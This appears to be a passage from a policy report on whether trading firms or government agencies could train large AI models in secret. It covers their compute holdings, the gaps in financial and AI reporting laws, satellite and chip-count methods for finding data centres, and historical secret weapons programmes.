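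At 40% of its peak speed, High-Flyer's cluster could perform about 10²³ FLOP per day. GPT-3, the best-known large language model when High-Flyer was planning the cluster, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or three days at that rate. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken the cluster a month. These are best-case figures, because High-Flyer did not originally design the cluster for such large models. Still, by the end of 2021 a private fund had a machine that could have reproduced GPT-3 in a week or two, and no AI law required it to tell anyone.

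### How much computing other firms have

Some trading firms now have far more than that. XTX Markets, a London firm that trades $250 billion a day with about 300 employees, states on its website that its research cluster has over 25,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip). That is about 8,000 H100-equivalents if all the chips are A100s, or 25,000 if they are all H100s. The GPU count may be out of date, because an earlier press release gave the same number alongside 650 petabytes of storage, and the website now lists more than 1,000 petabytes.

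XTX is also building its own data centres in Kajaani, Finland. The first has 22.5 MW for computing equipment, and work on another was due to start in summer 2026, according to BeBeez. Data Center Dynamics reported that the whole campus could eventually reach 250 MW. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the first building could hold about 22,500 H100-equivalents and the full campus up to 250,000. Newer chips would raise both numbers.

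The trading firm Jane Street already runs tens of thousands of its own high-end GPUs, according to The Next Web (2026). In April 2026 it also committed about $6 billion to rent computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, including systems with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. As a rough estimate, if an H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour and the contract lasts five years, $6 billion would rent about 68,000 of them running continuously. Newer chips usually do more work per dollar, so the real number could be a good deal higher.

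A frontier developer has more computing power than these trading firms. In October 2025, xAI had an estimated 110,000 chips at a single site, Colossus 2, which was still growing. Counting each chip as two and a half H100s, that is equivalent to 275,000 H100s. XTX's stated cluster is between 3% and 9% of that size, and Jane Street's rented capacity might be a quarter of it.

But a firm doesn't need to match xAI to train a large model. XTX could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months to a year if it used its entire cluster at 40% of peak speed. That much compute is about thirty times what V3 used, and it is the threshold in several of the AI laws below. XTX would have to suspend most of its trading research during the run. Nothing public suggests that XTX or Jane Street is planning such a run.

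Outsiders know about XTX's computers because the firm advertises them to recruits. They know about Jane Street's $6 billion order because CoreWeave (2026), a listed company, announced it to please shareholders. A trading firm that wants secrecy must also persuade its suppliers to keep quiet. Rivals such as Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities also use machine learning heavily, and a list based on announcements could easily miss a cluster bigger than XTX's.

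### Why trading firms keep their methods secret

A trading method makes money only while few others use it. Suppose a firm notices that a certain pattern of orders usually comes before a small rise in a share's price. It buys when it sees the pattern and sells after the rise. If a competitor learns of the pattern and buys a moment earlier, the price rises before the first firm can act, and the profit disappears. Patents don't help much, because an applicant has to publish the method. Firms therefore use confidentiality agreements, bar departing staff by contract from joining a rival for a year or more, and tell each team only what it needs to know.

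Jane Street's experience in India shows how much a leak can harm a trading firm. In 2024 the firm sued a rival, Millennium, and two of its former traders, alleging that they had taken a valuable strategy. The court proceedings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and had made about $1 billion in 2023. India's securities regulator already had the trading records, but it began examining Jane Street's trades only after press reports of the lawsuit. In July 2025 it temporarily barred the firm from the market, alleging manipulation, which Jane Street denies.

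Trading firms routinely refuse to discuss their computers, which makes an AI project easier to hide because another refusal surprises nobody. Their secrecy is also weak evidence of such a project, since they would be just as secretive about ordinary price forecasts.

### Turning a price model into a general one

A price model is much narrower than a language model. It might take in the last thousand changes in the buy and sell orders for one share and output a single number, the expected change in price over the next ten seconds. XTX produces forecasts like this for more than 50,000 shares, currencies and other instruments. A very good price model could earn billions, but it couldn't write a sentence, break into a computer or explain how to grow a virus.

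A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text of every kind. To do that well across textbooks, computer code and conversations, it has to pick up facts, grammar and some ability to reason. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser. The dangerous abilities described in the first section come from this broad training.

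To build a language model, a firm would need new training data, a new training objective and months of computer time. It could collect most of the text from the web or from free datasets. It would also need researchers who know how to train language models, although DeepSeek's first team included people on loan from High-Flyer, and Liang says DeepSeek filled its core technical posts mostly with recent graduates.

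A firm could move to large language models with almost no change to its building. An and colleagues chose A100s with modest memory because most of the models they had in mind in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters. When large language models arrived, they added connectors between pairs of chips to speed up data exchange. Outsiders would not have seen a new building, and power use needn't have changed much.

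The best reason to doubt that a trading firm will do this in secret is that it makes little business sense. While the cluster is training a general model, it isn't improving forecasts. If the firm wants a language model to read company reports or write code, it can pay for the best commercial one or download a good open-weight one, and a home-made model that lagged behind both would give it no advantage. The researchers it would need can earn as much at an AI company and publish some of their work there. Even Liang didn't claim that DeepSeek was a sensible investment, telling Yu, "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't."

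That remark also weakens the argument, because Liang went ahead anyway. He could do so because he held 99% of the voting rights in High-Flyer, according to Baptista. Many trading firms are private companies with very few owners, so one rich and curious founder may be enough to start such a project. A firm would also have an obvious business reason to build a general system in secret if such a system became better than people at finding new trading strategies.

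Other Chinese funds have followed High-Flyer. OODA Loop's *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer's path to AI* names Baiont Quant, Wizard Quant and Mingshi Investment among the fund managers that joined what it calls an AI arms race. According to a machine-written summary attached to Liu's article, Jiukun Investment, working with Microsoft Research Asia, reproduced R1's results in February 2025 and published a paper. These efforts are public, so they show that funds are interested in AI but not that any of them is hiding a general model.

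A firm is more likely to train an open-weight model further on its own data, which is cheaper. Dozens of firms may already be doing so. Most of these systems are probably harmless, but they would be the hardest for a regulator to find.

### What financial supervisors receive

Trading firms already report a great deal to financial supervisors, but nearly all of it concerns what they own, what they owe and how they control their orders.

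Since 2012, US investment advisers with at least $150 million in private funds have filed Form PF, a confidential report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They report each fund's size, borrowing and performance, and the biggest hedge fund advisers add details of their exposures every quarter. The form has included a question about how much of a fund's money is in high-frequency strategies, which is about as close as it comes to covering technology. It has no questions about chips, computing or what the fund's models can do. A firm that trades only its owners' money generally doesn't file Form PF, because it has no outside investors to protect.

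Form 13F is public, but it covers less. Managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities must list their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The list leaves out short positions, currencies and most futures. Some holdings can incidentally suggest an interest in computing. Alongside its $6 billion rental deal with CoreWeave, Jane Street bought $1 billion of the company's shares at $109 each. Those roughly nine million shares would normally appear on the form, but the rental contract wouldn't, because it isn't a security.

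The US market-access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, covers orders on their way to an exchange, but it doesn't require brokers to report whether a simple script or a huge neural network produced them. Brokers with direct access must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes, and their chief executives must certify the controls every year. These requirements are the same for both kinds of software. The rule is meant to prevent accidents like the one at Knight Capital, which lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule.

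In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises American futures markets, proposed that certain automated traders keep their source code ready for government inspection without a subpoena. The proposal covered only trading algorithms. The industry objected that such inspections would endanger its most valuable secrets, and the commission withdrew the plan in 2020.

European supervisors can ask for more. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of each trading venue it uses. It must also test its systems and make sure they have "sufficient capacity", which means capacity to handle a rush of orders, not to train models. More detailed rules require the firm to stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

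Article 17 also lets the home regulator demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests, and further information about its algorithmic trading and "the systems used for that trading". That wording probably covers a price model and perhaps the cluster that trained it. It doesn't cover a general model that the firm keeps for other work. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, so roughly the same applies to XTX in London.

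China's rules on automated trading, in force since October 2024, require high-frequency traders to report the location of their servers and the results of system tests. The rules come closer than the American forms to requiring disclosure of computing equipment, but they concern the servers used for trading, which are usually near an exchange, whereas a research cluster like Fire-Flyer 2 can be anywhere.

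Under these rules, then, supervisors don't routinely learn how much AI computing a firm has or what its models can do. They could still find out, because SEC examiners can inspect the books of registered brokers and advisers, and a computing bill of several billion dollars would be hard to miss. But the examiners would be looking for risks to investors and markets, and one who saw the bill would most likely accept that a trading firm needs computers for trading. The firm's profits might also look odd, although good forecasting can produce the same profits without a general AI system.

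### How AI laws treat a model that stays inside the firm

AI laws concern the model itself. Suppose a New York fund with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general language model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its staff use the model to read documents and write code, and nobody outside the firm ever gets access.

| Rule | Training threshold (FLOP) | Dates | Does it cover this fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if California can apply its law to the fund |
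| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | About 10²³ as a guide, 10²⁵ for stricter duties | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Unclear |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | Yes, until its revocation |

California's SB 53 can apply to a fund that trains a model only for its own use. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) described the law as likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold. The fund would therefore qualify from the first day of training, even if it never released the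 model. If the fund and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million, it would also be a large frontier developer, with more duties.

One of those duties would make the project public. A large developer must publish a document on its website explaining how it handles catastrophic risks from its frontier models, including risks from internal use. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the public can't request them. The fund could redact trade secrets from the published document, but readers would still learn from it that the fund had such a model.

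The fund would not have to publish the report that developers release with each new model. That duty begins when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. In the report, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Without it, the public would learn that the model existed but not much about what it could do.

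California would depend on the fund, or one of its employees, to come forward. A fund that does all its work in New York might also argue that California has no authority over it. A fund that doesn't want to report can legally avoid SB 53 by building a narrow model, because the law covers only a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. XTX could use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that only forecasts prices and have no obligations under the law.

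The law doesn't cover a general model that is small enough. V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 3% of the threshold. The fund could also take someone else's open-weight model and train it a bit further, because the definition of a frontier developer is based on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use". AGORA's text includes the legislators' finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

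Since its amendment in early 2026, New York's RAISE Act has used almost the same definitions. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so the fund couldn't claim that the law didn't apply to it. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, though not most hedge funds, so it may find it easier than an emergency office to recognise a financial firm with an unusual amount of computing. But registration also depends on the firm coming forward, and a model the size of V3 is exempt in New York, as it is in California.

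The reach of Illinois' SB 315 likewise depends on whether its duties start with training or only with release, how much computing or revenue triggers them, and whether the law covers systems built for one task. A duty that starts only with release would never apply to a model that a fund uses only internally.

The EU's thresholds are lower, but its law is less clear about private use. The European Commission treats about 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, so V3 would easily qualify. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its provider to notify the Commission within two weeks. But these duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's binding articles, exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential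 to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

A firm that trades its own money fits this exemption well. A hedge fund fits it less well, since it invests for clients and the model may be essential to that service. The same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Read on its own, that sentence would cover the New York fund, whose model is twenty times above the threshold. But recitals only guide the reading of the articles, and the fund's lawyers could reasonably argue that it needn't notify regulators because it never placed anything on the EU market. Training in Finland wouldn't settle the matter, because training a model in the EU isn't the same as offering it there.

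The clearest reporting requirement for computing was in a US rule that no longer exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very large general models with possible military uses or serious dangers. They had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. This applied whether or not they released the model, so a fund training such a model would have had to report before it finished. Anyone who bought or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they used it for.

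The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. Even if XTX's 25,000 GPUs were all H100s, they would have reached at most a quarter of that, so the firm would not have had to report them unless it used them for a very large training run. A full 250 MW campus in the United States could have exceeded the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have required regular reports.

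## How small a computing site can outsiders find?

The rules for trading firms mostly rely on the firms to come forward, but outsiders can also look for their computing sites. Using only public and commercial information, researchers can usually find a site that draws more than about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding it. Smaller sites become harder to distinguish from other air-conditioned buildings. The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, however, and the figure is irrelevant to a project that rents computers at a well-known site.

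### From a news story to a number of chips

Epoch AI keeps what is probably the most detailed public map of AI data centres, which listed 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Their computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (15,700 MW). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers add a site.

They start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in another database. In one case they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county on Google Earth for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes reveals others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

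The researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation in the satellite picture. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. The generators stand in rows along the walls, and an American substation looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. A warehouse may have the same large flat roof, but it is unlikely to have all three of these features.

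Permits provide some of the details missing from the picture. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which pollute the air when they run. The permit lists the number of generators and the power of each, and the application often names the owner and includes blueprints. The generators' total capacity roughly indicates the site's peak power, but it is less reliable at the largest sites, where the backup may cover much less than the full load.

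The researchers can also estimate power by counting cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. They fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. Then

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

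where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle per minute, which works out at almost exactly the same figure. If the overhead is 1.1 (an assumption), the computers inside can draw about 190 MW.

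To estimate how many chips a building holds, the researchers work out which chips the owner was receiving about three months before it opened. They then divide the electrical power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the whole site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power. At that ratio, the building with seven towers would hold about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

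These estimates seem fairly good. The product specifications suggest that the cooling figure could be wrong by a factor of two either way, but where the researchers had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they had adjusted it using the same data. They also made at least one big mistake. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

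The number of chips would be harder to estimate for a secret project, because the method depends on knowing who owns them. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site on the map, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, or 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips has 81,000 and 170 MW, or 480 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An analyst who found a 100 MW building without knowing who owned it therefore couldn't tell from its roof whether it held 48,000 H100-equivalents or 118,000.

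On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The estimate was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and 44% in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the rise came as the group expanded its research, which suggests that sites are usually missing from the map because nobody has looked for them yet. The researchers also concentrate on large sites and leave out most of those that opened before 2024.

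The map therefore provides little information about sites near 10 MW. The average site on it has about 160 MW for computing alone, and its makers acknowledge that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing.

### Watching a known site

Tracking a known site by satellite is much easier than finding an unknown one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst studies two large data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and doesn't attempt a worldwide count.

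The Emirati company Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had started work on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. A press release the following April wrongly said the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

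Two fenced construction yards were visible at Ajman in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced anything. The analyst identified them in hindsight, already knowing that the site was a data centre. In May 2024 the yards could have been for almost anything, so they are weak evidence that outsiders could spot a secret project early.

The Memphis site is Colossus, an older site near Colossus 2. Its owner, xAI, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight had shown 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and the analyst counted 12 in a satellite image from October. Aerial and satellite images can show that a company has exceeded its permit, at least when people know where the site is and what the permit allows, and care enough to count.

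The Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows that this also works in a country that publishes less. Epoch AI's researchers dated the start of land clearing to October 2023 and judged that the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. They could tell partly because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so spinning fans leave coloured smears in its images. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above some of the first building's cooling towers but none above those of another building, where a crane was still at work. By May that building was running too. But Horinger was never secret, and the land clearing followed an official ceremony.

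Without such a lead, it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centres, because the buildings can look too generic, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. Automated detection across whole regions is still mostly an idea. Cost is another obstacle. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million at list prices, excluding analysis. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new roofs, but their pixels are ten metres wide, too coarse to show fans. A rival state with its own satellites doesn't have to pay these prices, and may be much better at finding data centres than the public record suggests.

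### What gives a site away at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten work out which signs remain as a site gets smaller. Each row below describes a site with a tenth of the computing power of the one above it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might see | How distinctive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large halls, a substation, long rows of generators and cooling units | Hard to mistake once someone looks |
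| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or the ground | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

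The sharp change between 10,000 and 1,000 comes from the cooling equipment. Cooling towers and the large plants that go with them only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. Below that, builders generally buy air-cooled chillers, which plenty of ordinary buildings also have, so the most useful sign disappears rather than shrinking gradually with the site.

Other search methods have similar limits. A plane or drone can take much sharper pictures than a satellite, but the pictures show the same chillers, and the aircraft needs access to the airspace. A utility's records would show a steady 10 MW load, but a 1 MW load could belong to a cold store or a telephone exchange, and a 100 kW load would not stand out among millions of customers in the United States. Intercepting network traffic is of limited help because the chips in a cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. Vibration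 and noise sensors can reveal underground activity, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

Thermal cameras on satellites are the newest option. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that it said showed activity inside a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu sells these images, so it has an interest in making them sound useful. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. A thermal image may show that machines are running, but it may not show whether they are bitcoin miners or AI chips, since both give off heat.

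Since the limit depends on heat, the amount of computing below it varies with the hardware. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents, and at Colossus 2's it supports about 11,800. An agency or fund using the newest chips could fit more than twice as much computing into the same inconspicuous building as one using Huawei's. As chips do more work per watt, a site that satellites can barely detect will hold more computing.

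Among the projects described in earlier sections, XTX's first building in Finland, at 22.5 MW, and the planned centre near Ypsilanti, at 50 MW or more, are clearly above the line. High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer 2 was clearly below it, drawing only about 3 MW. The hypothetical site on a military base that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would draw about the same amount.

### The evidence for 10 MW

The figure is based mainly on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for identifying data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the available sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer had labelled one of the smallest as a small university cluster.

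They don't report how many sites above 10 MW the program found, so its perfect score is hard to judge. If it found 10 out of 10, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such sites in general, at 95% confidence. If it found 100 out of 100, it could miss up to about 3%.

The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that normally found half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest of the four was 3.2 MW, and the sample contains nothing between that and 10 MW, so these results don't show whether the program works well at 5 MW. They do suggest that it would have had trouble finding a site like Fire-Flyer 2, which is close in size to the largest miss.

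The 10 MW figure is credible because the cooling equipment changes at about that size. Neither piece of evidence would be very convincing alone, but together they support a rough limit between 3 and 10 MW for this kind of search.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that outsiders can detect sites of that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open research.

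The limit also applies only if the owner isn't deliberately hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say the uncertainty is large and the question needs more research. This wider range applies to a government or fund with strong reasons for secrecy.

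### A hundred false alarms for one find

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when secret sites are rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Suppose one of them houses a secret AI project, and a test always detects that site but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would produce 100 to 300 false alarms, so any given flagged site would have less than a 1% chance of being the secret one.

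Someone would then have to check each site. If a team needs a week per site, one team could take nearly six years to check 300 sites, and ten teams about seven months. The checks might take longer in practice, because very few people would let a team in based on a test that is wrong more than 99 times in 100.

The same test produces far fewer false alarms on large sites, because there are fewer sites to check. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag only 3 to 13 of them. Searchers who can't start from a list of data centres would have to test commercial buildings in general. The United States has about six million of these, so the same rate would produce about 60,000 false alarms.

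A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If one test uses satellite pictures and another uses electricity records, and each wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, both should flag only one to three of the 10,000 to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining these two tests largely for this reason. But their mistakes are somewhat related. A large refrigerated warehouse has prominent cooling equipment and a steady electricity load, so both tests could easily flag it. The utility also has to share its records, which it might do for a domestic regulator but not for a foreign state or a journalist.

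### Working backwards from chip sales

Outsiders can start with the number of chips sold and subtract those with known owners, instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips out of a world total of 20.2 million, which leaves about 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million with Chinese owners and 3.36 million belonging to everyone else.

Most of the 4.5 million can be roughly accounted for. Epoch AI puts the Chinese chips in a single group because it has left the breakdown by customer for later work. The others, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, belong mainly to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, and to ordinary businesses, research laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave alone has 850 MW of data centres in operation, enough for several hundred thousand chips. Further tracing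 could reduce the 4.5 million to the roughly one million mentioned in the first section.

The "chips" in this count are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total close to the 20.2 million in this count. A million missing H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or about three million old A100s.

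A hidden site can't contain more chips than are missing, so the number of missing chips limits its size. If a million H100-equivalents are missing and all of them are in one place, the site would draw around 1,000 MW. That is about two thirds the size of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Satellite images would very probably reveal a far smaller building, so the limit is of little practical use.

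The count also doesn't show that any hidden site exists. A chip counts as missing if analysts couldn't match it to an owner using company accounts, industry estimates and news reports. If 2,000 banks, hospitals, universities and engineering firms each bought 500 chips without announcing it, they would account for all one million missing chips.

The missing million could also come from errors in the count. The estimate for Google's own chips, known as TPUs, has a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the missing million. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, though it cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024.

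The limit also applies only if no secret project uses the traced chips. The count shows which company owns a chip, but not where the chip is or who uses it. If an agency runs its work on Amazon's chips, those chips still count as traced.

Despite these problems, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, whereas almost anyone can put up a building, and developers may increasingly be able to train one model across many sites. But tracking would mean following each chip from the factory, which an estimate made later from sales figures can't replace. It would require registries and inspections that don't exist yet.

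### Known buildings, unknown users

The discussion so far, including the 10 MW limit, applies only to projects with their own buildings. A project that rents computing can stay hidden even if outsiders have found every data centre in the world, because finding a data centre doesn't reveal who its customers are. A tenant could use 50 MW of an 800 MW campus without changing anything a satellite can see.

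Even a good analysis of a site may reveal little about who uses it. Epoch AI's entry for Google's Omaha site lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". Its entry for Horinger lists Huawei as the owner of the chips but doesn't list a user. AI companies commonly rent computers from cloud companies, and the parties often keep secret which building a deal covers.

Statistics on chips have the same gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, hardly appear in it. A separate project tries to estimate who uses the chips, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it covers only the leading AI developers, so it would not include a hedge fund or an intelligence agency.

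Suppose a trading firm rents 68,000 H100-equivalents from CoreWeave, which is roughly what Jane Street's $6 billion might buy. At one kilowatt each, they need 68 MW, about 8% of CoreWeave's 850 MW. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* estimates 82 MW and 88,000 H100-equivalents for one possible location, a site in Virginia. Coloured smears on the site's cooling fans show that a building there is running, but the fans would look the same whether the chips were working for a trading firm, an AI company or a thousand small customers.

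The trading firm in this example has no construction site, cooling towers or air-quality permit of its own. The public would hear of its project only if the firm, the cloud company or somebody who worked there mentioned it, as CoreWeave did with Jane Street's order. Even then, the public would know only that the firm had a lot of computing, not what it was for. A financial regulator can ask the firm for the contract, but it first needs a reason to ask.

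An agency that works through a contractor is even harder to identify. The contractor's name is on the building permit and the chip order, and the agency may have classified the contract. Amazon is a partial exception, because it advertises this business. It announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion to build nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with separate regions for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Analysts will probably find those buildings, since 1.3 GW is more than Colossus 2's computing equipment draws. But they can't tell from outside which agency is using which hall, or whether it is training a model or running one it has bought.

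Some agencies own large, well-known buildings themselves. The National Security Agency has acknowledged its data centre at Bluffdale, Utah, and anyone can see it on Google Earth, but the images don't show how much of the computing inside is AI.

Governments have the same difficulty with foreign cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that estimates of China's computing vary widely, and argues that the United States can't know how China uses it without seeing into cloud companies' operations. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. The ownership figures credit those computers to foreign cloud companies, and even a complete map of data centres inside China would miss them.

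The cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has reserved and usually how much power those chips draw. It may not know what the customer is training, particularly if its staff can't enter the rooms where classified work is done. A domestic regulator with the right legal powers could demand a fund's rental records from the cloud company without the fund's cooperation. But employees of an agency's contractor who could answer such a demand are often legally forbidden to do so.

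## Would staff, defectors or foreign spies reveal a secret project?

People inside a project know things that satellites cannot see, such as who rents a data centre, what its chips are computing, and how well the finished system works. Past secret programmes give some idea of how long insiders keep quiet and whom they eventually tell. Some insiders told a foreign government, which then kept the secret too.

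### Five secret programmes

The table counts each detection delay from the start of the programme.

| Programme | Start | A rival learns | The public learns | What revealed it | Delay (rival / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb | August 1942 | By early 1942 | August 1945 | Soviet spies; the US announcement after Hiroshima | None / 3 years |
| Soviet biological weapons, expanded programme | 1973 | 1979–80 (suspicion), 1989 (confirmation) | 1980 (suspicion), 1992 (confirmation) | An anthrax leak; a defector; President Yeltsin's admission | 6 to 16 years / 7 to 19 years |
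| Iraq's uranium enrichment with electromagnets | 1982 | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | A defector, then international inspectors | 9 years / 9 years |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment site | About 2000 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | Foreign intelligence; an exile group | Up to 2 years / 2 years |
| Public-key cryptography at Britain's GCHQ | 1969 | No known discovery | December 1997 | GCHQ's own announcement | Unknown / 28 years |

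Soviet spies passed on Britain's plans for an atomic bomb in 1941, the year before the US Army took over the American project in August 1942. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, later each gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and getting it twice reassured them that it wasn't American disinformation. By 1945 Moscow knew that the project existed, what it was for and a good deal about its capability, while the American public knew none of this until after Hiroshima.

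The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The doubt lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme in detail. The British and American governments complained to Moscow in private, and the public got official confirmation only in 1992.

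Western agencies missed Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, calutrons, partly because they were watching for centrifuge parts. Calutrons are huge electromagnets that the Manhattan Project had used and that most experts considered obsolete. An engineer who defected after the Gulf War told the Americans about them, and inspectors then photographed Iraqi trucks driving the equipment away.

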